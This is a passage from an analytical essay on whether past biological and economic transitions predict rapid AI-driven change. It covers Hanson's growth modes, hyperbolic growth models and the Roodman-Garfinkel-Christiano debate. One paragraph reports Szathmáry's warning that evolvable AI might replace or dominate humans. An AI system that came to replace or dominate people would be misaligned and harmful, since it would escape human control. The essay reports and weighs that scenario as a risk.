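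Biologists disagree about how soon AI might evolve without human control. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, and argues that evolvable AI may soon emerge. Boudry replies that current development is closer to the domestication of animals, since people control reproduction at each stage, and that the paper overstates how near the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that uncertainty is no reason to delay precautions, but this does not resolve the dispute over timing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators lack a reproducible way to determine when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. Without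 one, it is hard to say how close present systems are.

### What membership would imply for speed

If AI did meet the criteria, the pace of the transition would depend heavily on the route. When children inherit AI from their parents, selection on the person-AI pairs can work only as fast as people reproduce. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, but 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years. Rainey calls a union of people and AI "imminently realizable", but a society could soon do no more than introduce the rule that starts the process. He expects dependence to follow rapidly but doesn't estimate how many generations it would take.

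Companies copied using AI could evolve faster, because copying them would not require waiting for children to grow up. AI systems evolving by themselves could be faster still. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* puts the current ratio at 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation. If a human generation lasts 30 years, an AI generation lasts roughly three to fourteen months.

In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI replaces people or at least dominates them. This is the most alarming outcome, and it involves no merger. Such AI would resemble the Tasmanian devils' tumours, a lineage that arose from its host and then competed with it. West and colleagues' conditions would exclude this outcome because no independent units would have joined, but the broader definition might include it as a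 new inheritance system. Major transitions could therefore include both a merger lasting centuries and a replacement lasting years.

Membership in the class is also weak evidence about the size of the effect. Robin and colleagues use a separate term, "major system transition", for the transformation of whole ecosystems, because a new kind of individual may not cause such a transformation. They say single-celled eukaryotes remained a minor part of a bacterial world for about a billion years. Evolutionary success also doesn't translate directly into economic growth. Fitness in these models means the number of descendants, and a line of AI systems could multiply by attracting computing power without raising gross world product at any particular rate.

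Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" because AI could inherit acquired improvements and redesign itself, whereas organisms must wait for useful mutations. This is a serious argument for expecting rapid change, but it relies on a difference between AI and the cells and colonies of earlier transitions. A forecaster who uses it to predict rapid change is therefore taking an inside view of AI rather than drawing on the reference class.

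## Hanson's growth modes and the forecast drawn from them

Unlike the biological series, the economic series contains a quantity that a forecaster can track from era to era. Hanson based a forecast on it in his paper on growth modes, written in 1998 and revised in 2000. Earlier modellers of very long-run growth had used population. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to examine economic output over so long a span.

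### The data

Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product from 2 million BC to AD 2000. Most come from De Long, who assumed that, among poor people, output per person is linearly related to the rate of population growth. He used the growth rate to estimate output per person, then multiplied it by population. Hanson states the results as the number of people that the output could support at subsistence level.

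For dates before 10,000 BC, De Long had used population figures published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. By 10,000 BC there were about four million. These figures imply that the forager population grew 50-fold in the first interval, doubling about every 220,000 years, and eightfold in the second, doubling about every 250,000 years. The two rates are close, but three crude numbers are weak evidence for two million years of steady growth. The researchers who made the newer estimates concluded only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period.

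### Adding up exponentials

Hanson's simplest model adds several growth modes together. A fast mode starts too small to visibly affect the total, but it eventually overtakes the slower modes and determines how fast the whole economy grows.

Four modes added together, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fit the 54 points with an average error of 1.8%. Hanson also describes the fit as pleasing to the eye. For comparison, he fitted a hyperbolic curve, the simplest form of the rival view that growth has accelerated continuously. Its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004.

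The mode with the 58-year doubling time dominates from 1730 to 1903, but Hanson could not match it to any distinct way of producing things. He concluded that it only smooths the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum of exponentials makes too abrupt. Leaving it out made the fit visibly much worse.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

Hanson therefore tried a formula in which the sharpness of each transition can vary. Economists call it a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form, and often use it to describe how easily one input can replace another:

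*C*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the contribution of the old mode, *y* is the contribution of the new one, and *a* is a power that Hanson estimates from the data. The effect of *a* is easiest to see in the growth rate of the total, which is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates *g*₁ and *g*₂:

growth of *C* = (1 − *w*)*g*₁ + *w g*₂, where *w* = *y*ᵃ / (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)

The weight *w* rises from near 0 to near 1 as the new mode takes over, and equals one half when the two contributions are equal. If *a* is 1, the formula is a plain sum. If *a* is very large, *w* jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as *y* passes *x*. If *a* is close to 0, *w* stays near one half even when *y* is much larger than *x*, so the transition is slow.

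With three modes and two transition powers, the CES model has as many free parameters as the sum of four modes. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. Hanson prefers it. The results are as follows, with the growth of animal brains added as an earlier mode:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before | Transition power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
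| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Foragers | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 doublings | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 doublings | 0.094 |

A speed-up of 7.2 doublings means the doubling time halved 7.2 times, so growth became nearly 150 times as fast (2^7.2). The other two speed-ups were about 150-fold and 250-fold. This similarity is the main support in Hanson's paper for the premise that past shifts resemble one another.

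The two transition powers differ greatly. By the formula for *w*, farming's weight reached 90% once its contribution was 2.5 times that of foraging, but industry's contribution would have to be about 14 billion times that of farming to reach the same weight. Farming's weight took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, while industry's takes about 430 years, centred on 2020.

Hanson reads a power above 1 as a sign that the new mode replaced the old one, and a power below 1 as a sign that the two helped each other. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, but better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied technology to farms. This reading is sensible, but it conflicts with the date of 2020. If industry overtook the old mode only then, much of the twentieth century's non-farming economy has to count as part of the old mode. Hanson suggests that the real novelty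 may have been the spread of knowledge through networks of scientific specialists. A simpler explanation is that the Industrial Revolution reached different countries at different times, so a world total blends many local transitions into one slow one.

### Why animal brains are in the table

Hanson includes brain size, which is not a measure of output, only as a reference. He includes it because he thinks an economy of human-like creatures could not arise until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain, so brain growth was the process that mattered before human population growth.

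The 34-million-year doubling time for brain size combines two estimates from fossils. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to body mass raised to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million years. Brain size therefore doubled 1/50 + (2/3)/70, or about 0.03, times per million years, which is once every 34 million years. That makes about 16 doublings over the 550 million years since animals became common in the fossil record.

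These figures describe the largest animals and the largest brains. Hanson acknowledges in a popular essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), that the typical animal hardly changed in size and that only the spread between small and large animals widened. World product is a total over everybody, so it is a different kind of quantity from the size of the largest brain. Leaving brains out wouldn't change the forecast of growth rates much, since the two remaining speed-ups are 7.9 and 7.2. But it would leave one fewer case supporting the claim that speed-ups are alike, and it would remove the latest date Hanson derives for the next shift.

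### From past speed-ups to a doubling time in weeks

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will be a fresh draw from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so each past value serves as a sample of what may come. The calculation divides industry's doubling time by each speed-up in turn:

- 6.3 years ÷ 2^7.2 is about 0.043 years, or 2.2 weeks.
- 6.3 years ÷ 2^7.3 is about 0.040 years, or 2.1 weeks.
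- 6.3 years ÷ 2^7.9 is about 0.026 years, or 1.4 weeks.

Hanson's own figures are 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks, and the small differences come from rounding. An economy that doubled every 2.2 weeks would grow more than ten million times larger in a year. Hanson calls the estimate remarkably precise.

The forecast's precision depends on the choice of model. The sum of four modes splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller steps, in which the growth rate doubles 3.9 and 1.9 times. A next step of either size would shorten that model's 15-year doubling time to one year or four years, respectively. Steps the size of the model's two larger speed-ups would shorten it to about three weeks or about five weeks. The same data, fitted almost equally well, therefore support new doubling times from a few weeks to four years.

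A transition as gradual as the industrial one would still be quick. The weight *w* shifts at a speed proportional to *a* times the difference between the two growth rates, so a much faster new mode takes over much sooner even if *a* is the same. With a power of 0.094 and a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, *w* would rise from 10% to 90% in about three years. Hanson's 2004 essay works through an example in which the world economy is growing at 6% a year in 2040:

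| Year | Growth of the world economy |
|---|---|
| 2040 | 6% |
| 2042 | 8% |
| 2043 | 14% |
| 2044 | 50% |
| 2045 | 150% |
| 2046 | 500% |

In 2041 the change would be no larger than an ordinary yearly fluctuation. From 2042 to 2046 the economy would grow about 28-fold. Hanson worries that people who didn't believe in the transition until they saw it might have no time to find a source of income other than wages.

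### Two ways of dating the next shift

Hanson's dates for the next shift depend on which doublings he counts.

In one method, Hanson compares world product at the end of a mode's period with what the earlier modes alone would have produced, and expresses the ratio in doublings. By this measure, foraging added 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6. Industry had added more than 9.2 by 2000, so by these precedents the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

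The other method counts doublings of the mode's own contribution from the date it becomes the largest, which for industry is 2020. Farming doubled about 7.6 times while it dominated, and the same number of doublings at 6.3 years each takes industry to 2067. Using foraging's 8.9 doublings gives 2075, and using the 16 doublings of brain growth gives 2120.

The methods disagree because industry's transition is so slow. Most of industry's growth came before 2020, and starting the count in that year leaves it out. Hanson suggests that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that the chance of discovering one rises with the size of the economy. Both suggestions depend on how large the economy has become, so they don't favour the later dates. The method that measures this size most directly gives dates that have already passed.

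The model that sums four growth modes gives four more dates: 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. Of the ten dates in the paper, three had passed before Hanson revised it. His conclusion that a shift is likely within the next century reasonably summarizes the other seven, most of which fall between 2032 and 2075, but they are spread far too widely to support a forecast of any particular decade.

### Tests against later growth

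Hanson tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the twentieth century. World product in his series grew 37-fold from 1900 to 2000. The sum of four modes forecast 35-fold growth. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition 40 years too late. The error is modest in yearly terms, with forecast growth of about 3.1% against an actual 3.7%.

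The test has limited bearing on the main forecast. Industrial growth was well under way by 1900, so Hanson was checking whether the models could extend an existing mode, not whether past modes help predict a new one. A harder test is to apply the forecasting method to the Industrial Revolution, using the table's doubling times for the earlier modes. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two speed-ups known by then, about 150-fold and 250-fold, gives a new doubling time of 3.7 to 6 years. That is close to the 6.3 years in the CES model, though several times faster than any growth the world economy has sustained. The predicted date would have been badly wrong, with industry taking over around AD 3200 if farming had lasted for as many doublings as foraging, and around AD 9700 if it had lasted for 16.

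The years since 2000 provide evidence that Hanson did not have. The CES model implies that growth is climbing towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or 11.6% a year. It would be unfair to expect that figure already, because the climb is slow. With a power of 0.094 and a midpoint in 2020, the formula gives growth of about 5.1% in 2000 and 5.9% in 2026, and growth does not reach 10% until about 2200. Actual growth has been lower and has not climbed:

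| Period | CES model | Sum of four modes | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 to 2000, from data up to 1900 | 22-fold | 35-fold | 37-fold |
| 2000 to 2019, from data up to 2000 | 2.7-fold | 2.4-fold | 2-fold |
| Growth in 2026 | 5.9% | 4.7% | 3.1% |

The CES model implies that output in 2026 should be four times what it was in 2000. According to Roodman, output doubled from 2000 to 2019. Had it kept growing at that pace, without the contraction of 2020, it would be only about 2.6 times as large in 2026 as in 2000. Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* gives a growth rate of 2.9% for 2024. The rate for 2026 is the International Monetary Fund's October forecast, as reported in ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

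Part of the shortfall may come from measurement. Hanson put the current doubling time at about 15 years, but Statistics Times' *World GDP* shows output growing 8.4-fold from 1960 to 2023, which means it doubled about every 20 years. De Long's series therefore seems to grow faster than official statistics, so comparing the two will make either model look too optimistic.

A difference in measurement cannot explain why growth has not sped up. Under the CES model, growth should have risen from about 4% a year in the 1960s to nearly 6% now, but the official average from 1960 to 2023 was 3.4%, and the fastest single year was 1964. Hanson himself wrote in IEEE Spectrum that figures for 1950 to 2003 gave little support to the idea that growth had recently accelerated, although his preferred model implies that the growth rate rose by about 40% over those years.

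None of this rules out another growth mode, which could arrive after a long period of steady growth. But it weakens the case for a two-week doubling time, because the calculation uses the 6.3-year figure twice. Assuming the next speed-up equals the last one, Hanson divides 6.3 years by the size of that speed-up, which is itself 909 ÷ 6.3. The result is 6.3² ÷ 909, so tripling industry's doubling time makes the next one nine times as long. With the 19 years observed from 2000 to 2019, the next doubling time would be nearly five months instead of 2.3 weeks, and the last speed-up would be only 48-fold, a fifth of the one before it. Doubling output every five months would still be extraordinary, but the close agreement between past speed-ups, which made the forecast look precise, depends on an acceleration that has not happened.

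### How the forecast changed

Hanson has restated the forecast many times since 1998:

| Date | Doubling time after the shift | When the shift comes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Within a century |
| October 2000 | Two weeks or less | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | Already overdue, or by about 2075 |
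| 2016 | A few weeks to a few months | Within a century or so |
| After 2016 | A month or less | Within roughly a century |

The wide range in the top row comes from *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a short announcement of the paper, and matches the results of the plain sum. The range narrowed when Hanson adopted the CES model. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), published in the same month, presented a separate theory of investment that led to a slower outcome, with a switch to very fast growth about a century and a half away unless some technology greatly raised the return on investment. When the technologist Hal Finney circulated the 2004 essay on a mailing list, he quoted Hanson's earlier view that a single new technology was unlikely to cause such a switch quickly, and asked how the two positions fitted together. According to the essay, machines able to replace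 almost all human labour would be an exception.

Hanson's wording became more cautious during 2000, even though his forecast became slightly more extreme. In the May version, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change. In the later version, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, he changed this to "could see", and in the abstract he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode. In the opening of the 2008 magazine article, he was bolder and expected a greater upheaval than those brought by farming and industry. On his blog, he called that opening a bit too bold and printed his last draft, in which he said only that such a change may come and might be just as dramatic as the earlier ones.

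From 2008 Hanson also changed the arithmetic, describing industry by its observed doubling time of 15 years, which made its speed-up over farming 60-fold instead of about 150-fold. In a 2016 interview, Fox Business' *What the History of Humanity's 3 Great Accelerations Suggests*, he said that each new age had brought growth at least 50 times faster. His book *The Age of Em*, published that year, describes a future economy run by computer copies of human brains and allows for a doubling time of months. These later versions are easier to defend because they no longer depend on the 6.3-year figure, but they lose most of the regularity that made the 2000 forecast striking.

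*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* extends the series further back. Hanson adds a mode in which the genomes of living things doubled in size about every half billion years. He starts it some ten billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Brain size then doubled about every 30 million years, only some 17 times as fast. If the next speed-up were that small, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double roughly every 11 months. Hanson still forecasts a doubling every month or faster, based on the speed-ups of the last few modes. He also expects the new mode to last only a year or so before another replaces it.

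Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* draws a much milder forecast from the same eras. It observes that yearly growth was under a hundredth of a percent in the stone age, a fraction of a percent under farming and a single-digit percentage under industry. The essay continues the pattern to a fourth age of double-digit growth, in which the economy doubles within years, and proposes AI as the cause. The three eras fit either extrapolation, but Hanson gets a doubling time of weeks because he multiplies the growth rate by a past ratio, while the essay only moves it from single to double digits.

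## One continuous acceleration or separate jumps

Hanson's forecast depends on growth having occurred in separate modes. An alternative view is that larger economies grow faster, so growth has sped up all along, and farming and industry are bumps on a single curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) illustrates this with a graph of world output since 10,000 BC, in which the horizontal axis shows the time left until 2047 on a logarithmic scale. Plotted this way, the figures lie close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as "gentle ripples".

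The curve looks smooth partly because of the choice of scale. The five centuries from 1500 to 2000 take up about four-fifths as much of the axis as the 11,500 years before them, so a change that took two recent centuries looks gradual. The year 2047 also comes from Roodman's own model. The case for a single curve therefore depends on the underlying equation and how well it fits the data.

### Why this kind of growth reaches infinity

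Let *y* be the size of the economy or the population. The equation is:

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

The constant *s* sets the overall pace, and *B* determines how strongly the growth rate depends on *y*. If *B* is 0, the growth rate never changes and *y* grows exponentially. If *B* is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and every doubling of *y* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*.

An exponential curve eventually passes any limit, but it is finite on every date. A hyperbolic curve is not. To see why, take the quantity *x* = *y*^(−*B*), which shrinks as *y* grows. Its growth rate is −*B* times that of *y*, or −*sB* × *y*^*B*. Multiplying by *x* gives its change per year, which is simply −*sB*. Since this is a constant, *x* falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, and *y* is infinite when *x* is zero. The time left is:

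time left = 1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

An economy growing at 1% a year with a *B* of 0.5 therefore has 200 years left. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives the same figure, based on De Long's output estimates, which suggest a *B* of roughly 0.5 to 0.75.

Each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before. With a *B* of 0.55, the value Roodman prefers, that factor is 0.68. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the rest follow quickly:

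| Doubling | How long it takes | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 years | 43 years |
| Second | 13.7 years | 29 years |
| Third | 9.3 years | 20 years |
| Fifth | 4.4 years | 9.4 years |
| Tenth | 8 months | 17 months |
| Twentieth | 5 days | 11 days |

If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes 0.683 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 20 ÷ (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years. If *B* were 1, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the total would be 40 years.

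### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) fitted this kind of curve to the human population. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food and space. *Doomsday* argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may be more productive.

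They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained this formula, in which *t* is the year:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent equals 1/*B*, so *B* is almost exactly 1. The formula had a typical error of 7% and seemed stable. The researchers calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date of infinite population to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

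The date 2026.87 falls on Friday, 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of 5.5 years either way.

The day has passed without incident, but the formula worked for longer than its reputation suggests. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, about halfway between the paper and doomsday. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also dates population's departure from the formula to the 1990s. The gap then grew quickly. For mid-2019, the formula gives about 25 billion people, but the actual population was 7.6 billion.

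The trend broke because women had fewer children. According to Roodman, births per woman fell from an average of 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Von Foerster and colleagues had thought that only a deliberate control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", could hold families to a little above two children, but the world has come close to that level without one. Roodman cites a common explanation, that better technology raised the demand for skilled workers, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If that is right, the technical progress that had sped up population growth also ended the acceleration. There was no sign of this change in the previous 2,000 years of population figures.

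### More people, more ideas

The failure of the population forecast leaves open whether output still follows such a curve. That depends on what caused the acceleration. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in which people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. It has three parts:

1. Output depends on technology *A*, population *P* and a fixed amount of land, so output = *A* × *P*^*α*, with *α* below 1. Doubling the population on the same land less than doubles output.
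2. Extra output feeds extra people until income per person is back at subsistence. Population therefore rises in proportion to *A*^(1/(1−*α*)).
3. Anyone may have a useful idea, and everyone can use it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.

Together these make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, which is the growth equation with a *B* of 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates from a million years ago to around 1960, just before fertility fell. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of *B* were 1.03 and 1.22 in two versions of the test.

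The third part is the most doubtful, since new ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. In a more general version, the yearly addition to technology is proportional to *P*^*b* × *A*^*c*, where a low *c* means that past discoveries make new ones harder. Then:

*B* = *b* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *α*)

Suppose *b* is 1 and *α* is two thirds. In Kremer's original case, *c* is 1 and *B* is 1. If *c* is 0, so that technology no longer helps research, *B* is still two thirds. The mechanism can therefore still work when ideas are considerably harder to find, but only up to a point. Roodman converts a well-known estimate of American research productivity since 1930 into a *c* of about −2.1, which would make *B* slightly negative. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, likewise found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if a key parameter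 is estimated from recent data.

Garfinkel, a researcher who spent months on early growth data, also finds the mechanism too simple as history. It explains faster growth in 1950 than in 10,000 BC mainly by population size, and leaves institutions, culture and energy sources in the error term. He adds that, if ideas get slightly harder to find, the theory implies that a planet of hunter-gatherers with today's population should soon innovate faster than we do, though he admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman replies that economists count institutions and customs as technology, and that more people usually means more societies trying different arrangements that others can copy. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate as inventions do. He seems right, because a society can lose good institutions much more easily than it can forget an invention like the wheel.

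### Roodman's model with chance added

Roodman applies the growth equation to output instead of population, which makes the fall in fertility less damaging. The standard growth model, associated with the economist Robert Solow, assumes that technology improves at a rate set outside the model, and this assumption keeps long-run growth steady. Roodman drops the assumption by letting society reinvest output in technology as well as in everything else.

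In a simple example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input gains four units, rising from 2 to 6. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36. Output therefore grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

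Earlier writers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated each departure from it as a separate error. In Roodman's model, chance events change what happens next:

d*Y* = (*sY*^(1+*B*) + *δY*) d*t* + *σ*√(*Y* × *Y*^(1+*B*)) d*W*

*Y* is gross world product. The first bracket contains the growth equation and a term *δ* for steady losses. The last term adds random shocks, where *σ* sets their size and d*W* is a random step. A plague leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly, so a single bad shock can delay a takeoff by centuries. Of 20 simulated histories that start from the actual figure for 10,000 BC, one reaches infinity by 3000 BC and others still have not by AD 5000.

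Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 output figures from 10,000 BC to 2019. It gives a *B* of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and clearly rejects exponential growth. Starting from output in 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. Including older data, or annual figures since 1950, moves the median to between 2041 and 2073. The calculated chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, but this is not a real probability because it is conditional on the equation being correct.

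### Why the model's date is so early

World output in Roodman's series grew by 2.9% in 2019. That is also the growth rate at the start of the 20-year doubling in the table above, so adding 63 years gives 2082 for the infinity. The fitted model gives a date 35 years earlier because it ignores the current growth rate and works out growth from the size of the economy. Output in 2019 was $73,640 billion in 1990 prices, so:

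0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.071

The model's growth rate for 2019 is therefore about 7% a year, more than twice the actual rate. At 7%, the rule for the time left gives 25 years, and the random shocks delay the median to 2047. In effect, the forecast treats the slow growth of recent decades as bad luck that ends immediately.

That is hard to accept given how long the slow growth has lasted. Output grew almost ninefold from 1960 to 2019. With a *B* of 0.55, that increase should have more than tripled the growth rate, but in Roodman's own series, growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s.

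The model underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution. When Roodman fitted it only to figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. A result at least that far from the median, in either direction, has a probability of about 0.1, which is unusual but not strong evidence against the model. However, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the earlier surge, and every figure since 1990 has been at a low percentile. The model's shocks are independent of one another, so such runs of high or low results should be rare, and a formal test rejects independence (*p* = 0.007). Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth looks like a break with the past.

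### Reading an impossible forecast

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and he names some things the model neglects. It treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. Correcting this would make output finite, but it could still become enormous. The model also holds investment rates fixed, although people would surely change their behaviour in a world changing so fast.

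The third omission is the limited supply of the energy and natural resources that production uses. Roodman ran a version of the model in which resources slowly renew themselves and economic activity depletes them. Output accelerated as before, then resources ran down and output collapsed to almost nothing.

He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and that output might one day soar or crash. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a surge. This reading is sensible, but it loses most of the model's value for forecasting, because it gives no date for a surge and supports predictions of a crash just as much.

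Roodman's stronger point, about the burden of proof, is that economists tend to regard steady growth as normal and acceleration as strange, even though their models produce steady growth only because they assume it. Population growth is the most natural candidate for what keeps growth steady, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same rate.

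### The dispute over which model to prefer

Garfinkel's article led to a long public exchange in 2020 with Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Garfinkel argued that estimates of growth before 1500 are too poor to show a continuous acceleration. Christiano accepted much of this, so the debate turned to which model to favor when the data can't be used to distinguish between them.

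Christiano first argued that Hanson's model has more free parameters, the numbers a modeller can adjust to fit the data. A smooth hyperbolic curve has three (*s*, *B* and a starting size), a sum of three exponential modes has six, and the four-mode sum that Hanson fitted has eight. Extra parameters improve the fit even when the model is wrong, so Hanson's much smaller errors are weaker evidence for separate modes than they look. Christiano added that three steady modes fit badly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate kept rising through that period. Garfinkel replied that a transition that took centuries and spread unevenly between countries need not look like two clean exponentials. Potatoes and maize from the Americas may also have caused much of the early rise in population.

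This is a reasonable defence of a break around 1800, but not of Hanson's version of one. Garfinkel himself thinks the most likely alternative to the hyperbolic curve is that growth within each era was irregular and stayed below some rough ceiling. A forecaster can't derive a doubling time from growth that irregular.

Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about whether "discrete revolutions" are more than folklore. Christiano argued that people take separate growth modes seriously only because they already sense that farming and industry were revolutions, and that Garfinkel could not rely on this intuition while dismissing other guesswork. He made a partial exception for farming, because farmed food could overtake foraged food in the way a faster mode overtakes a slower one in Hanson's sum.

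Garfinkel answered that most prominent economic historians see the Industrial Revolution as a real change in how growth worked, and gave reasons of his own:

- **Place.** The key inventions came disproportionately from Britain, while China, with something like 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period.
- **Differences between countries.** South Korea has grown far faster than North Korea for reasons unrelated to size, so obstacles other than a small population can hold growth back.
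- **Energy.** Before coal, nearly all useful energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. That limited how much each person could produce.

Christiano objected that a long list of differences counts against a sudden break unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel's best answer was the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and work in trade and manufacturing spread literacy. This addresses the objection because each change helps cause another. The argument from place is also strong against Kremer's mechanism, which doesn't explain why a small country would lead. It is weaker against a continuous curve with a large random component, and Christiano thought Europe was already well ahead technologically by 1700.

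The economic historian Anton Howes argued that the gains from any one innovation run out, as when every farm that can use a tractor has one. Total output appears to grow smoothly when many such gains follow closely, and to stagnate when they are far apart. An innovation in a small sector also barely affects the total. A smooth curve for world output is therefore compatible with abrupt changes from individual innovations.

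Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano but, citing the high output of 1820, conceded that growth may be best seen as episodic. He had two objections to the episodic view: nobody had written down a compact theory that produces episodes, and a sum of exponentials, taken literally, means that the seeds of every later revolution were present at the start. He also pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, although any value above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed. His estimate from population figures up to 1700 put *B* between about −0.2 and 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value but not steady growth or a moderate acceleration.

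### What depends on the choice

Roodman observed that a series of separate jumps can also end in a singularity. Suppose that Hanson's next mode doubles output every two weeks and lasts for nine doublings, or 18 weeks. If each later mode is 150 times as fast as the one before and lasts for as many doublings, the second takes about 20 hours and the third about 8 minutes. Even an infinite series of these modes would take less than a day longer than the first mode alone.

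Across Hanson's past modes, the growth rate rises with output about as fast as it does on the continuous curve. At both the farming and the industrial transition, the growth rate doubled roughly nine times for every ten doublings of output in the previous mode. That corresponds to a *B* of about 0.9, between Roodman's estimate and Kremer's. The two camps disagree about whether growth accelerated in separate jumps or continuously, but much less about how much it has accelerated.

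The difference still matters for forecasting. If growth has accelerated continuously, there are no separate transitions to count, and the first premise of the argument from past shifts is false. Hanson's estimates of the date and size of the next shift would lose their basis. Growth would still be expected to accelerate, but more slowly. Starting from 2.9% a year and with a *B* of 0.55, growth would take about 56 years to reach 30%, and output would rise roughly 55-fold on the way. In Hanson's example, the economy goes from ordinary growth to more than 30% within four years.

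The recent slowdown also matters more if growth has been one continuous acceleration. Christiano suggests that each doubling of output brings some chance of a significant acceleration. World output has doubled about three times since 1960 without one, which is substantial evidence against a coming acceleration if we count by doublings, but almost none if we count by years. He accepts that this raises the odds of continued stagnation, and sums up the historical case for a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not". He thinks this is enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and then looks at the technology itself. Garfinkel reaches a fairly similar conclusion. He thinks the two jumps so far suggest a better than even chance of at least one more, though a lower chance than the hyperbolic curve implies.

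The old data also cannot show whether a larger population or a larger economy caused the acceleration, because the two grew together for most of history. AI Impacts points out that if population was the cause, a deep slowdown is likely unless machines can replace the missing people.

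## How sudden the past transitions were

Forecasters who expect AI to change the world abruptly often assume that earlier transitions were abrupt too. Biologists and archaeologists can check this by dating each transition directly, without fitting a curve to world output. Whether a transition counts as sudden depends partly on the timescale it is compared with. A change that took two thousand years would have been imperceptible to the people living through it, but very fast compared with the two million years of foraging before it. A new kind of organism or economy can also appear quickly in one place and then take much longer to spread.

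### The eukaryotic cell

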